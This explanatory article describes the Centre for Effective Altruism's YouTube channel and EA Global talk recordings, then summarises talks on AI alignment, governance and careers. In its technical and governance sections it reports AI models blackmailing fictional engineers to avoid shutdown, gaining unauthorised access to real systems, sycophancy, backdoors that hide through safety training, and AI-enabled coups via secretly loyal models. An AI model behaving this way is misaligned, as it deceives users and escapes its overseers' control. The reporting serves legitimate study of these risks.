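# The Centre for Effective Altruism's YouTube channel and its EA Global talk recordings

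## What is the channel, and how does a conference talk reach it?

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is a charity that supports the effective altruism movement and runs its main conferences. It films some of the conference sessions and posts them on its YouTube channel. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, using evidence and reasoning, and to act on the answer. Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded CEA in 2012. The movement's interests have widened since then, and the channel now has talks on cash transfers to people in extreme poverty, the welfare of farmed shrimp, air pollution in South Asia and nuclear arms control. Many others are about AI safety, which is work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI and includes technical research and policy.

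EA Global (EAG) is CEA's main conference series. People must apply to attend, and CEA looks for applicants who already understand the movement's core ideas and are acting on them, often in their jobs. On its application page, *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better*, CEA writes that it keeps the conferences selective to "create a curated networking experience for attendees". Attendees must be at least 18, and the default ticket costs $500, though students and job seekers can ask for a free one. EAGx (the "x" copies TEDx) is a related set of regional conferences, generally open to people newer to effective altruism. Local organisers run these with money and support from CEA. CEA's staff pick the speakers at EA Global, but the local organisers pick those at EAGx, so CEA's channel carries many talks that CEA did not choose.

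The conferences go back to an Effective Altruism Summit in 2013. The first three under the name EA Global took place within a month in 2015, in Mountain View, Oxford and Melbourne. Elon Musk, MacAskill and the computer scientist Stuart Russell spoke at the largest, held at Google in Mountain View, where Musk and Russell also joined a panel on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. Dylan Matthews of Vox liked parts of the weekend but thought it dwelt on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, possibly at the expense of causes like extreme poverty. By August 2025 CEA had run 24 EA Globals, with more than 18,000 attendees since 2018, according to *10 years of EA Global* (2025), its collection of staff memories.

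### Where the recordings are

The earliest recordings had no permanent location. In November 2015, *EA Global Videos* (2015), an index of the Mountain View sessions, linked to a Vimeo channel called Cyperus Media, where people curious about the conference were unlikely to look. By May 2016, the compiler could replace most of these links with links to an official YouTube channel. The index marks nine talks or sessions as missing, including the superintelligence panel with Musk and Russell.

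The older YouTube channel, "Effective Altruism Global", holds most EA Global talks up to 2016, and CEA's own channel holds most of those since. This division comes from Michael A's *Where to find EA-related videos*, a directory on the EA Forum, CEA's discussion site for the movement. Michael A qualifies both claims with "I think", so a talk from around 2016 could be on either channel. EAGx talks are more scattered. The Australian organisers' own channel starts in 2019, and most of their earlier talks are on Effective Altruism Australia's channel.

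CEA's YouTube channel is now called "Effective Altruism", so it is easy to confuse with the older archive. It had 11.8 thousand subscribers in March 2026, according to the copy of CEA's conference page in Longterm Wiki's *What is EA Global?*. The January 2026 essay *How to Improve EA's Presence on YouTube* lists it as one of roughly six channels that cover a wide range of EA topics and have more than ten thousand subscribers. Neither source gives a video count.

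### From the stage to the upload

CEA invites speakers to give talks at EA Global. It takes suggestions through a public form, and people may suggest themselves, but it doesn't promise a slot or a reply. Amy Labenz, CEA's director of events, recalls in *10 years of EA Global* that for years she held the preparatory call with every speaker herself, sometimes ten in a day. Staff also create sessions to fill gaps in the programme. When Angelina Li took over EA Global's content, her team wanted more on animal welfare, so she looked into who was working on aquatic animals and organised a panel for London in 2022 with speakers from the Shrimp Welfare Project, the Aquatic Life Institute and the Good Food Institute. The recording is on the channel, and CEA chose it as one of that year's highlights.

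CEA has never filmed every session, but its recordings include panels, workshops, fireside chats (on-stage interviews with a speaker) and a briefing for people at their first EA Global. *Effective Altruism Global*, the EA Forum's reference entry on the series, says that most talks are recorded, but it was last edited in June 2022, before CEA cut back. The code of conduct forbids attendees to record others without permission, so they cannot fill the gap on their own.

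The events team cut back on recording in 2023, when it was trying to reduce its costs. That August, Eli Nathan, who then managed EA Global, wrote in *How much do EAGs cost and why* (2023) that the team was recording fewer sessions and simplifying its audiovisual set-ups "largely because our uploaded talks have historically had low view counts". At that year's London conference, audiovisual services and video recording together cost about £171,000, or roughly 9% of the budget. That figure includes sound and screens in the rooms, so CEA could have saved only part of it by filming less.

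Some conferences had fewer recorded talks than usual, but CEA still filmed over 100 that year, including some of its first in Spanish, from EAGxLatAm in Mexico City. At EA Global in Boston, it tried a cheaper method, recording audio of most talks, and planned to turn many of them into written posts. It was less enthusiastic about a reader's proposal to film the remaining sessions on phones.

After the conference, someone has to review the footage and get the speakers' agreement. When a reader asked about the talks from EAGxVirtual, an online conference, CEA answered that it would "need to review footage and confirm with speakers" before posting them. For an EAGx, the local team can do this work. In January 2023, Charlotte Darnell of CEA told a reader that the Rotterdam organisers were processing their videos and asking speakers for permission. Speakers can presumably refuse, so the channel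 may not include every recorded talk.

CEA announces the recordings in batches on the EA Forum. *2022 EA conference talks are now live* (Nathan and Darnell, 2023), posted on 18 January 2023, lists recordings from the three EA Globals of 2022 (London, San Francisco and Washington, D.C.) and from EAGx events in Boston, Oxford, Berlin and online. The next batch, announced on 27 November 2023, covered EA Globals in the Bay Area, London and Boston and EAGx conferences in Latin America, India, the Nordic countries and Berlin. Each post highlighted a selection of talks. AI was the main subject of one of the eight highlights in the first post and one of the eleven in the second. The highlights were selected for a general audience, so they are a poor guide to how much of the channel is about AI.

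The delay between a talk and its upload varies widely. The Boston talks of October 2023 were online about a month later. On 20 January 2023, a reader asked about the Latin American talks, and on 4 April Nathan reported that they were online. The longest delay on record is for the Bay Area conference of February 2025. Its talks were still missing that summer, after talks from the June conference in London had begun to appear. CEA attributed the delay to processing. A podcast that republishes the recordings carried the Bay Area talks on 2 September, more than six months after the event. CEA's announcements are only a rough guide to upload dates, since another podcast had an EAGxOxford talk in November 2022, almost two months before CEA announced that the 2022 recordings were online.

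Nathan and Darnell gave two reasons for recording the talks. Talks are a good way to learn about effective altruism and keep up with its causes, and recordings let people who could not attend "or who were busy in 1:1 meetings" watch in their own time. Many attendees fall into the second group, because much of an EA Global consists of private half-hour meetings between two people who have found each other on the conference app, and the standard advice is to prioritize these. In May 2023 the Forum user Chi objected to that advice in *EAG talks are underrated IMO*, describing a "meme" that one-to-ones are clearly the most valuable part of the event and that one should not really go to talks.

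The London conference in June 2025 drew 1,596 people, the most of any EA Global up to then. The organisers thought it likely that more than 10,000 meetings took place over the weekend, which is about a dozen per attendee if most were between two people. More than 400 people filled the room for the closing session with MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse. It was probably one of the best-attended sessions of the weekend, but around three quarters of the attendees were elsewhere.

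The channel also helps CEA advertise the next conference. The application page for the 2026 San Francisco conference, preserved by Longterm Wiki, links to the channel for examples of past talks.

### Transcripts and podcasts

Some talks are available as text on the EA Forum, where CEA has an account called EA Global for talks and transcripts from both conference series. The account has 383 posts, but several are little more than a link to a video. One San Francisco talk from 2016 has a note that CEA has not made a transcript yet, with an invitation to readers to help produce one. The newest post, a transcript of a Boston session on relations between the United States and China, is about two years old, and the ones before it date from around 2021.

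Speakers have partly filled the gap by publishing under their own names. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, posted the text of her Bay Area talk in May 2023, and Arden Koehler of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours did the same with her Boston talk in January 2024. This suited CEA, which had come to see written posts as a cheaper way than video to preserve talks. Text is also much quicker to search than video when a reader wants to check a speaker's exact claim.

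Two podcasts republish the recordings as audio. The older is *EA Talks*, formerly EARadio, which had 602 episodes in December 2025. Not all of these are conference talks, because the feed also carries lectures from other organisations, such as Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Some of those lectures are at the top of the episode list, and at least one was released in April 2023, so the podcast seems to have added little since about then.

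The other podcast, Aaron Bergman's *EAG Talks*, was running by August 2023. By January 2026 it had 214 episodes, each with a link to the matching video. Bergman also includes EAGx talks. The newest episodes in Apple's listing are the Bay Area talks of September 2025.

### The 2026 conferences

CEA scheduled three EA Globals for 2026, in San Francisco on 13–15 February, London on 29–31 May and New York on 16–18 October. Robert Harling, who leads the EA Global programme, announced the last two in his Forum notes, *RobertHarling's quick takes*. It is unclear from CEA's notices which of these conferences have recordings online. Harling released a first group of videos from London 2025 and promised more, so a conference can be only partly on the channel for some time. Judging by the delays of earlier years, the San Francisco and London talks have had time to appear by December 2026, while some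 New York talks may still be waiting for a speaker's permission or for editing.

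## What do its talks on technical AI safety research explain?

Technical AI safety research is the study of how to build, train and test AI systems so that they do what people want. Some of the channel's technical talks are introductions, and in others a researcher presents a single paper. The five talks below date from 2019 to about 2025. The first two explain the problem, and the other three cover experiments and theory about how models learn.

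### Two maps of the problem

The earliest of the five talks is Paul Christiano's, from EA Global in 2019, when he was a researcher at OpenAI. He linked to the video and slides in a post, *AI alignment landscape*. A written version, *Current work in AI alignment*, is dated 3 April 2020.

Christiano split the goal of making AI go well into three jobs: making AI competent, making it aligned, and coping with its effects on the world, which is mostly work for governments. He used "aligned" in the narrow sense of "intent-aligned", meaning that an AI system is trying to do what a person wants. A travel assistant that books the wrong flight because it misread a date is incompetent, while one that books a worse flight because its training rewarded commissions is misaligned, even if it is very good at booking flights.

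Aligning an AI system may take extra money or time, or reduce the system's performance. Christiano called this the alignment tax. Companies and governments can agree to accept it, or researchers can reduce it by finding safe methods that work about as well as unsafe ones. Christiano worked on reducing it for systems that learn from data, and he divided that work into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that rewards the right behaviour. Inner alignment means making sure that the trained system pursues that objective, including in situations unlike its training.

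The hard part of outer alignment is supervising an AI on tasks that no human teacher understands. In one proposal, amplification, people break a difficult question into easier ones, and a model learns to imitate the answers they reach together. People then use copies of that model to tackle harder questions, and the cycle repeats. In another proposal, debate, AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Debate works only if judging an argument is easier than making one and lying is harder than exposing a lie.

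Events in 2026 support the distinction between competence and alignment, since skilled models still showed alignment faults. In July, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and an outside evaluator's misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its operational security and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

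Rohin Shah's 2020 talk, *What's been happening in AI alignment?*, covered much of the same ground but organised it by problem and proposed solution. Shah was then a sixth-year doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and he drew on a literature review he had recently written, most likely *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*. He called outer alignment "the specification problem". Engineers train AI as though they had a perfect description of good behaviour in every possible situation, which they never have.

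The main remedy Shah described is for the AI to learn from people what they want. In an "assistance game", a human knows the goal but cannot state it fully, and the AI has to infer it and help. Because the AI is uncertain about the goal, it has reason to ask questions. It also has reason to let people switch it off, since an attempt to do so is evidence that it has been helping badly. Shah added that these games require an extreme amount of computation and a good model of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences, which social scientists have found very hard to build.

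Learning from people also has limits. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo helped win a game with a famous move that no human would have played. It could find the move because Go has an exact definition of winning, but an AI that depends on human approval will not learn good actions that people fail to recognise as good. Shah's other example was an AI that has to write a new novel and instead stitches together passages from five library books. A supervisor would have to search the whole library to catch it, unless they could see how the AI had produced the text.

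Shah explained inner alignment with noughts and crosses. A programmer who runs an automatic search for a program that plays the game well may eventually find one that itself searches through possible moves for the best. Training a neural network is also a search, so it too might produce a system that searches for ways to reach a goal of its own. That goal need only match the intended one on the training examples, so a system trained on noughts and crosses might keep trying to get three in a row when switched to Connect Four. The main remedy available in 2020 was adversarial training, in which a person or another AI looks for situations where the system behaves badly, and developers then train it not to.

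Shah left interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, outside his main scheme because it would help with almost every problem in it. Two leading interpretability teams have since turned to more immediate uses. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven co-authors (December 2025), described Google DeepMind's move from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to practical safety problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. One reason was that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so supervisors learn less from reading it. Shah's novel-writing example involves a similar difficulty.

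### Tests written by language models

Ethan Perez of Anthropic spoke at EA Global in the Bay Area in 2023 about how researchers can use AI systems to find risks in other AI systems. His examples included sycophancy (telling users what they seem to want to hear) and tendencies towards power-seeking and self-preservation.

The research is in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Perez and colleagues. Writing good test questions by hand is slow, so the researchers described a tendency to a language model and asked it for statements that someone with that tendency would agree with and statements they would reject. Another model helped filter out poor examples. The researchers then asked the model under test whether it would say each statement. They made 154 sets of questions this way, and human raters agreed with 90–100% of the labels marking which answer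 fitted the tendency.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers had an invented user give a short biography that hinted at the user's opinions, then ask a question on which people disagree. Larger models were more likely to give the answer the user would prefer. The largest, with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), did so more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and about language-processing research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to give the kind they prefer, did not remove the sycophancy. With more RLHF, models' answers also expressed a stronger wish to avoid being shut down.

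Those answers show what a model writes when asked about itself, which may differ from what it does when it has a task and some tools. Still, the questions were easy to produce, and they exposed a weakness in the standard training method before most people had used a chatbot. Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, devoted a talk in Boston that autumn to the problems of RLHF, and Bergman republished that too.

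The 2022 scores come from models that are now several generations old, but sycophancy did not go away. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users extravagantly and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI had tested the update, but the problem became clear only when users complained, according to Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*. Goodfire develops interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the view that ordinary testing is not enough. The episode still supports that view, because sycophancy was already a known failure.

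Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude looked for remedies to ten categories of alignment failure, one at a time. It searched the literature, proposed methods and training data, and trained models on its own. For all ten categories, it found changes that improved scores on public benchmarks without making the models less capable. In Christiano's terms, the alignment tax was close to zero, at least for failures that people already knew how to measure.

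### Backdoors that survive safety training

A better score doesn't prove that the bad behaviour has gone. Evan Hubinger spoke about this problem at EA Global in the Bay Area in 2024. He leads Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety methods. His talk presented the team's first paper, "Sleeper Agents".

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a model's input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so testers who don't know the trigger can easily miss the backdoor. Hubinger and his colleagues trained language models to have backdoors, then applied standard safety training and checked whether the backdoors remained.

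Misbehaviour set off by a hidden trigger often survived safety training. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) lists three methods that could leave it in place: supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers), RLHF, and adversarial training, the remedy Shah had described for inner alignment. In some cases adversarial training made the problem worse, because the models learned to recognise their triggers more precisely. They then looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

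The researchers trained the backdoor into the model on purpose, so their experiment shows that a backdoor can persist once a model has one, but not how often ordinary training would produce one. A deceptive strategy that a model learned by itself might be easier or harder to remove than a planted one. Even so, if a model did become deceptive, however it happened, developers could not assume that their usual training would fix it.

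At the same conference, Joe Carlsmith asked whether advanced AI systems would engage in "scheming" without anyone planting the behavior. He uses the word for an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later.

Researchers now have better evidence on bad behaviour that nobody planted, though not on hidden triggers. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which Hubinger co-wrote, attributes this largely to a gap in safety training. Almost all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, but in the tests the model acted on its own with software tools. Outside the situations it had trained on, Claude seemed to fall back on patterns from its original training text, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI.

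The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and did not give in. Its rate of misbehaviour in three test scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set of such examples.

They got a similar result from conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. These took about 3 million tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a short word), compared with about 85 million for the temptation examples. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

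The advice conversations look very different from the test, so the improvement is less likely to be limited to the test. The model trained on them also did better than the others in a separate, broader audit. Training on examples that closely resembled the test lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour in that audit, which made the test less useful as a warning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

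These results are more encouraging than those in *Sleeper Agents*, but the studies are hard to compare because Kutasov and colleagues were not trying to remove a backdoor. However, Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Hubinger, posting as evhub, judged most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), but remained very worried about future ones.

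### From training data to behaviour

Einar Urdshals gave a more mathematical talk on singular learning theory, probably at EAGxNordics in 2025. (Bergman doesn't date it, but lists it close to a talk by one of that conference's organisers.) Urdshals works at Timaeus, a research group that studies how training data shape a model's internal structure and behaviour. His slogan was that "you are what you eat" applies to AI systems too.

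The theory comes from the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. In a neural network, many different settings of the parameters produce the same behaviour, and this breaks assumptions that statisticians make about simpler models. Watanabe worked out which kinds of solution an idealised learner will favour. To a good approximation, it prefers the solution with the lowest value of

F = nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average error on them, and λ measures its effective complexity. A solution has a low λ if a relatively large range of parameter settings comes close to it.

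Suppose one solution has an error of 0.10 and a λ of 5, and another has an error of 0.05 and a λ of 50. With little data, the simpler solution has the lower F. Above about 8,100 examples, the more accurate one does, and the learner should switch to it. Researchers hope the theory will help them notice such switches in real models, including switches to unwanted behaviour. But the formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner, and companies train their models by other methods, so applying it to a commercial chatbot requires further assumptions.

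An experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows why the link between data and behaviour needs this sort of study. The researchers instructed a language model to answer in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists, which the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. This clean data brought out a backdoor in the newly trained model, which answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never when it didn't.

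More training does not explain the result. When the model was trained on twenty times as many of Michael's lists and no clean ones, it answered in German at most 4% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that simple regression is enough to explain this. As a simplification, suppose the model predicts the German habit as a × task + b × trigger, where the task is continuing a list of numbers and the trigger is the name Michael. Michael's lists always contain both, so the data determine only the sum a + b, and training tends to put most of the weight on a. The clean lists have the task without the trigger or the habit, so training on them pushes a towards zero and leaves b to account for the habit. When someone later mentions Michael and asks for a short story, the trigger is present without the task, so the model answers in German.

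The same thing happened with a safeguard called "inoculation prompting", in which developers explicitly ask for a bad behaviour during training so that the model will connect it with the request and behave well otherwise. The researchers trained a small model on examples of cheating on tasks, each with a request of this kind. When all the training data consisted of these examples, the model gave broadly misaligned answers to about 7% of prompts that included the same request, roughly the rate before training. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the rate rose to about 16%. The rate under an ordinary prompt did not change.

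This partly answers the objection to Sleeper Agents. The researchers still chose the data, but none of it contained the broad misalignment they later measured, so a developer could create a backdoor like this by accident. The models were small, at 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the size of the effect varied. One model picked up the German habit without any clean data when its training set was large enough. Michael's number lists were almost harmless by themselves, so a developer who screened only that batch would probably have passed them.

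## What do its talks on AI governance, strategy and careers argue?

The technical talks are mostly about AI systems that fail to do what people want. An AI system that reliably obeys its owner could cause other problems by making that owner very powerful. Several of the channel's talks on AI governance (the laws, institutions and company practices that shape how people build and use AI) are about who should have that power. Others are about whether AI deserves so much of the movement's attention, and what a listener should do about it.

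### Seizing power without followers

The researcher Tom Davidson studies dangers such as someone planting a backdoor to make an AI system secretly obey them. In a 2025 fireside chat, he and MacAskill discussed whether AI could help a small group seize power. Davidson also gave his own talk on the subject. In its description, which Bergman republishes, he rates a takeover by a few people as roughly as likely as a takeover by AI itself, and about as bad, but estimates that it has received only a tenth as much effort.

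The full argument is in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar and which comes from Forethought, a research group in Oxford. It starts by arguing that even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to run the state and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. If machines did all this work, a ruler would no longer need people's consent. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson added that a country would lose a practical reason to look after its citizens, since it could compete with other countries without them.

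The simplest route to a coup is through military robots that are openly loyal to a head of state, who might insist that they obey him as commander-in-chief. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officials under pressure from a rival power train robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never decide which takes priority.

A chief executive could instead use secret loyalty. Once AI systems had replaced most of his company's engineers, he could order those systems to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models. Those models would build the same loyalty into their successors, and an army might eventually buy models loyal to him. Forethought cites the sleeper agent experiments as evidence that a model's aims can be hidden, though it thinks that doing this to a prominent model unnoticed would have been hard in 2025.

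A small group might also keep the best AI for itself. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and if AI were speeding up AI research, a few months could give the group an enormous lead. It could then use its models to design weapons, hack into military systems or plan a political campaign. The group would not need to control a whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough in past coups when the plotters could stop everyone else from intervening.

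All this assumes AI far beyond what existed in 2025, and the military scenarios assume machines that can fully replace soldiers. Davidson has put the risk at about 10% over the next 30 years, according to the episode notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* (2025). That figure is a judgement, because there are no past cases to count.

Forethought wants AI companies to train their systems to refuse to help with coups, to let independent auditors look for secret loyalties, and to have security that can stop even their own senior executives from tampering with a model. One cheap measure is to store a digital fingerprint of each model in several places straight after training, so people can check later whether anyone has changed the model. Forethought also wants governments to buy military AI from several independent suppliers and make sure that no one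 person can direct enough of it to stage a coup.

The rules are hard to write because an AI system that follows the law still has to decide what to do in a constitutional crisis, when the authorities disagree about what the law is. Inserting a secret loyalty into a system may not be illegal. A determined leader could also remove many of the safeguards while gaining power. Forethought accepts this, but points out that nobody can abolish government oversight alone, and that some leaders may never consider a coup unless they see a clear opportunity.

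A reader of *AI-enabled coups*, the post announcing the report on the forum LessWrong, raised the more basic objection that preventing coups could do harm. Suppose that a human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover nearly all of it, and that a successful coup would remove the risk of an AI takeover by ending the race to build stronger systems. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 20% would then expect to lose about 20% of the future's value without a coup and only 10% with one.

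One reply was that a coup is a poor protection against AI takeover. Most people would oppose the plan and couldn't help supervise the AI systems, so the plotters would have to trust those systems completely. If the systems handed power back to the plotters, that would suggest they were well aligned and that an AI takeover had probably been unlikely anyway. The coup would then mostly have replaced a future with no takeover at all. This answers the arithmetic well, but it doesn't show that every safeguard is worth having. Alignment audits should reduce both risks. Wider access to powerful models is harder to judge, since it could also help terrorists or hostile states.

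Another reader worried that politicians who believed in the risk might install their own allies at AI companies, or speed up the race with China, to make sure any coup came from their side.

### Companies or governments

Forethought assigns work to both companies and governments. Jade Leung, then head of research and partnerships at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, argued in a 2018 talk that companies should act first. *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (Leung, 2019), the transcript of that talk, makes the case in three steps.

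Leung first argued that states are badly placed to lead at the start, because technology changes faster than legislation, AI crosses borders, and governments lack the expertise to judge where it is going. They therefore tend either to restrict AI early out of fear or to do too little too late. Leung then argued that the leading AI companies have the expertise, see new developments first and already work across many countries.

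Leung's third step was to argue that companies can have selfish reasons to govern AI well. Bad regulation is expensive, so a company has reason to behave as a sensible regulator would want before it has to. Public anger can also drive away customers and employees. Her best example was the companies that make DNA to order, which voluntarily began screening orders for malicious uses. The US government adopted the practice as policy a couple of years later.

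Leung acknowledged that companies cannot pass laws and that outside organisations are often better at checking whether companies keep their promises. When a questioner objected that AI companies are not democratic, she answered that it might be worth giving up some democracy for speed and better-designed rules. She admitted that she had not worked out what the public could do if the companies went the wrong way.

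One reader on the EA Forum told Leung that she had made a straw man of regulation, because a government can set broad principles and leave experts to fill in the details, or let companies choose their methods as long as they can show that they are safe. A few years after the talk, a GovAI researcher wrote there that events had made him less convinced of her first two steps. Politicians were paying much more attention to AI, the European Commission had proposed a broad AI law, and people had a better idea of which policies made sense. He still agreed that companies have some incentives to behave well, but was unsure that these outweigh their other incentives.

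In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for much more than voluntary leadership. He outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

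Leung was partly right, because a company produced the detailed plan, as she expected, but the plan depends on powers that only a state has. The plan also provides some of the recourse she could not find in 2018, since a government could stop a company before it trained a dangerous model.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning companies would shape the rules to suit themselves, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Leung's third step gives that suspicion some support. Companies that engage early to avoid costly rules have the same reason to write rules that cost their competitors more. A testing requirement that only the richest companies could afford would be a warning sign. Giving evaluators access to Anthropic's own models is less suspect, because it burdens Anthropic too. Davidson's work suggests another problem, that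 a head of state could misuse the power to decide who may train the strongest models.

### How strong is the case for working on AI?

At EA Global in London in 2018, Ben Garfinkel questioned whether the movement had good enough reasons to focus on AI. The headline of the transcript on the EA Forum originally left out his name, and one reader's friend took the talk for an official statement by CEA. The headline now includes his name.

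The usual argument for prioritizing AI was that the long-run future matters most, that technology will change it greatly, and that AI will probably change it more than most technologies. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel accepted these claims but argued that they weren't enough, because people also need leverage, a way to push events in a direction that is foreseeably good and lasts. The Industrial Revolution transformed the world, but an Englishman in 1780 who wanted it to go well for people today could probably have done very little.

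Garfinkel then looked at three more specific reasons for concern. AI might make war between great powers more likely, but hardly anyone had studied the question, and even a fairly large war might not affect the very long run. Early decisions about AI might become permanent, but history has few examples of decisions that lasted for centuries and had predictable effects.

Garfinkel spent longest on accidents. In the standard story, one AI system suddenly becomes far more capable than any other. Its owner gives it a simple goal, such as making paperclips, and it takes over the world's resources to make them. Garfinkel found this hard to connect with real AI research. He doubted that a single system would suddenly leap ahead. Researchers usually choose a goal or a form of feedback first, and the system becomes capable while it trains. Machines had also learned to do things that nobody can describe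 precisely, such as recognising faces, so he saw no obvious reason why they couldn't learn human preferences.

He still thought AI was possibly the most promising area to work in, because no other area had a decisive argument in its favour either and he estimated that fewer than a hundred people were working on AI's long-term risks. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, he still wanted the field to grow.

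Some readers thought Garfinkel had been too quick to compare AI with earlier technologies. One wrote that a steam engine could not kill everyone, but an AI accident might. Another pointed out that early choices could matter more for AI, because there are many ways to build a powerful AI system but only one good shape for a wheel. A reply on LessWrong, *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"*, agreed with him that the field had no good critics. Sceptical experts such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought the arguments so obviously wrong that they did not answer them in detail.

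Garfinkel has so far been right to doubt that AI would advance in sudden leaps. By April 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, according to Forethought, so no single system had left the others far behind. He was also right that machines can learn subtle preferences. A modern chatbot can infer that a factory owner who wants more paperclips does not want the world destroyed.

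But understanding what people want has not guaranteed good behaviour. Claude models blackmailed fictional engineers in tests, and Anthropic blamed the real intrusions of 2026 partly on a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, which is the paperclip story on a very small scale. Garfinkel's point about the order of training also looks weaker now, because developers give a language model most of its abilities by training it on a huge amount of text and do much of the work of shaping its behaviour afterwards. One of his main complaints was that the case for safety research depended on thought experiments. It no longer does, although none of this proves that an accident could end civilisation.

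He also doubted that people would do anything irreversible with AI soon. If they handed control to machines over a thousand years, he said, work done today could hardly affect the result. That timescale looks much too long now that Claude can search for remedies to alignment failures and train models on its own. He could still be right that today's safety work will have little lasting effect, because nobody can tell yet.

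Garfinkel ended with a warning about "justification drift". A community that stays interested in AI while its reasons keep changing may be looking for excuses. He admitted his own main concern had moved from accidents to instability. The recordings from 2025 give other reasons to work on AI, including coups and the welfare of AI systems. Some drift is likely, but the evidence for the original concern has strengthened since 2018, so the newer reasons look more like additions than replacements.

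### Could AI systems matter morally?

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, spoke at EA Global in the Bay Area in 2025 about insects, AI systems and other beings that might matter. According to the summary that Bergman republishes, he argued that humanity should include all "potentially significant beings" in its moral community. On this view, people don't need to be sure that an AI system can suffer before giving its interests some weight.

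Problems arise when there are many such beings. If a company ran a million copies of a chatbot, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of mattering as much as a person, multiplication would give them the combined weight of a thousand people. Sebo raised a version of this problem himself when he asked whether people should accept the "rebugnant conclusion", that enough tiny creatures together count for more than a few big ones. The name is a pun on the philosopher Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller and much happier one.

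Any such sum also needs a probability that the AI system is conscious, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that. Hayley Clatterbuck and Derek Shiller of the research organisation Rethink Priorities gave a talk on a framework for estimating this probability and how new advances should change it. Asking the system is not much help, because language models learn from what people have written about their feelings and could describe pain convincingly whether or not they felt any. Researchers who use a framework at least have to state which other evidence would change their minds, but a small error in a tiny probability can still make a large difference when it is multiplied by a million.

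### What should a listener do?

Habiba Islam, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, ran a careers workshop at EA Global in London in 2021, which is summarised in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of EA Talks*. Islam took her framework from an essay by Holden Karnofsky, who advised people concerned with the long-run future to focus on building aptitudes, or broad kinds of skill. Someone might become very good at research, management or communication, for example, and then look for the most useful place to apply that skill. Islam also explained her reservations about the approach. The approach suits AI safety fairly well, since a particular job may have changed or disappeared by the time a student is ready for it, but someone may spend years on a general skill and never move to the problem they meant to work on.

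At the same conference, Max Dalton of CEA advised people who already had such jobs to consider spending some time mentoring younger people, as a way to build the field they would want to be part of in five years.

In a more recent talk, an 80,000 Hours adviser called Matt drew on hundreds of career conversations. He spoke mainly about the "talent bar", the standard people must meet to get jobs at the movement's organisations, and how they should push themselves to meet it. The advice is useful before applying, but it could discourage capable people who already underrate themselves. Bergman also republishes a talk by the therapist Tim LeBon on perfectionism and imposter syndrome, which he describes as common problems in the effective altruism community.

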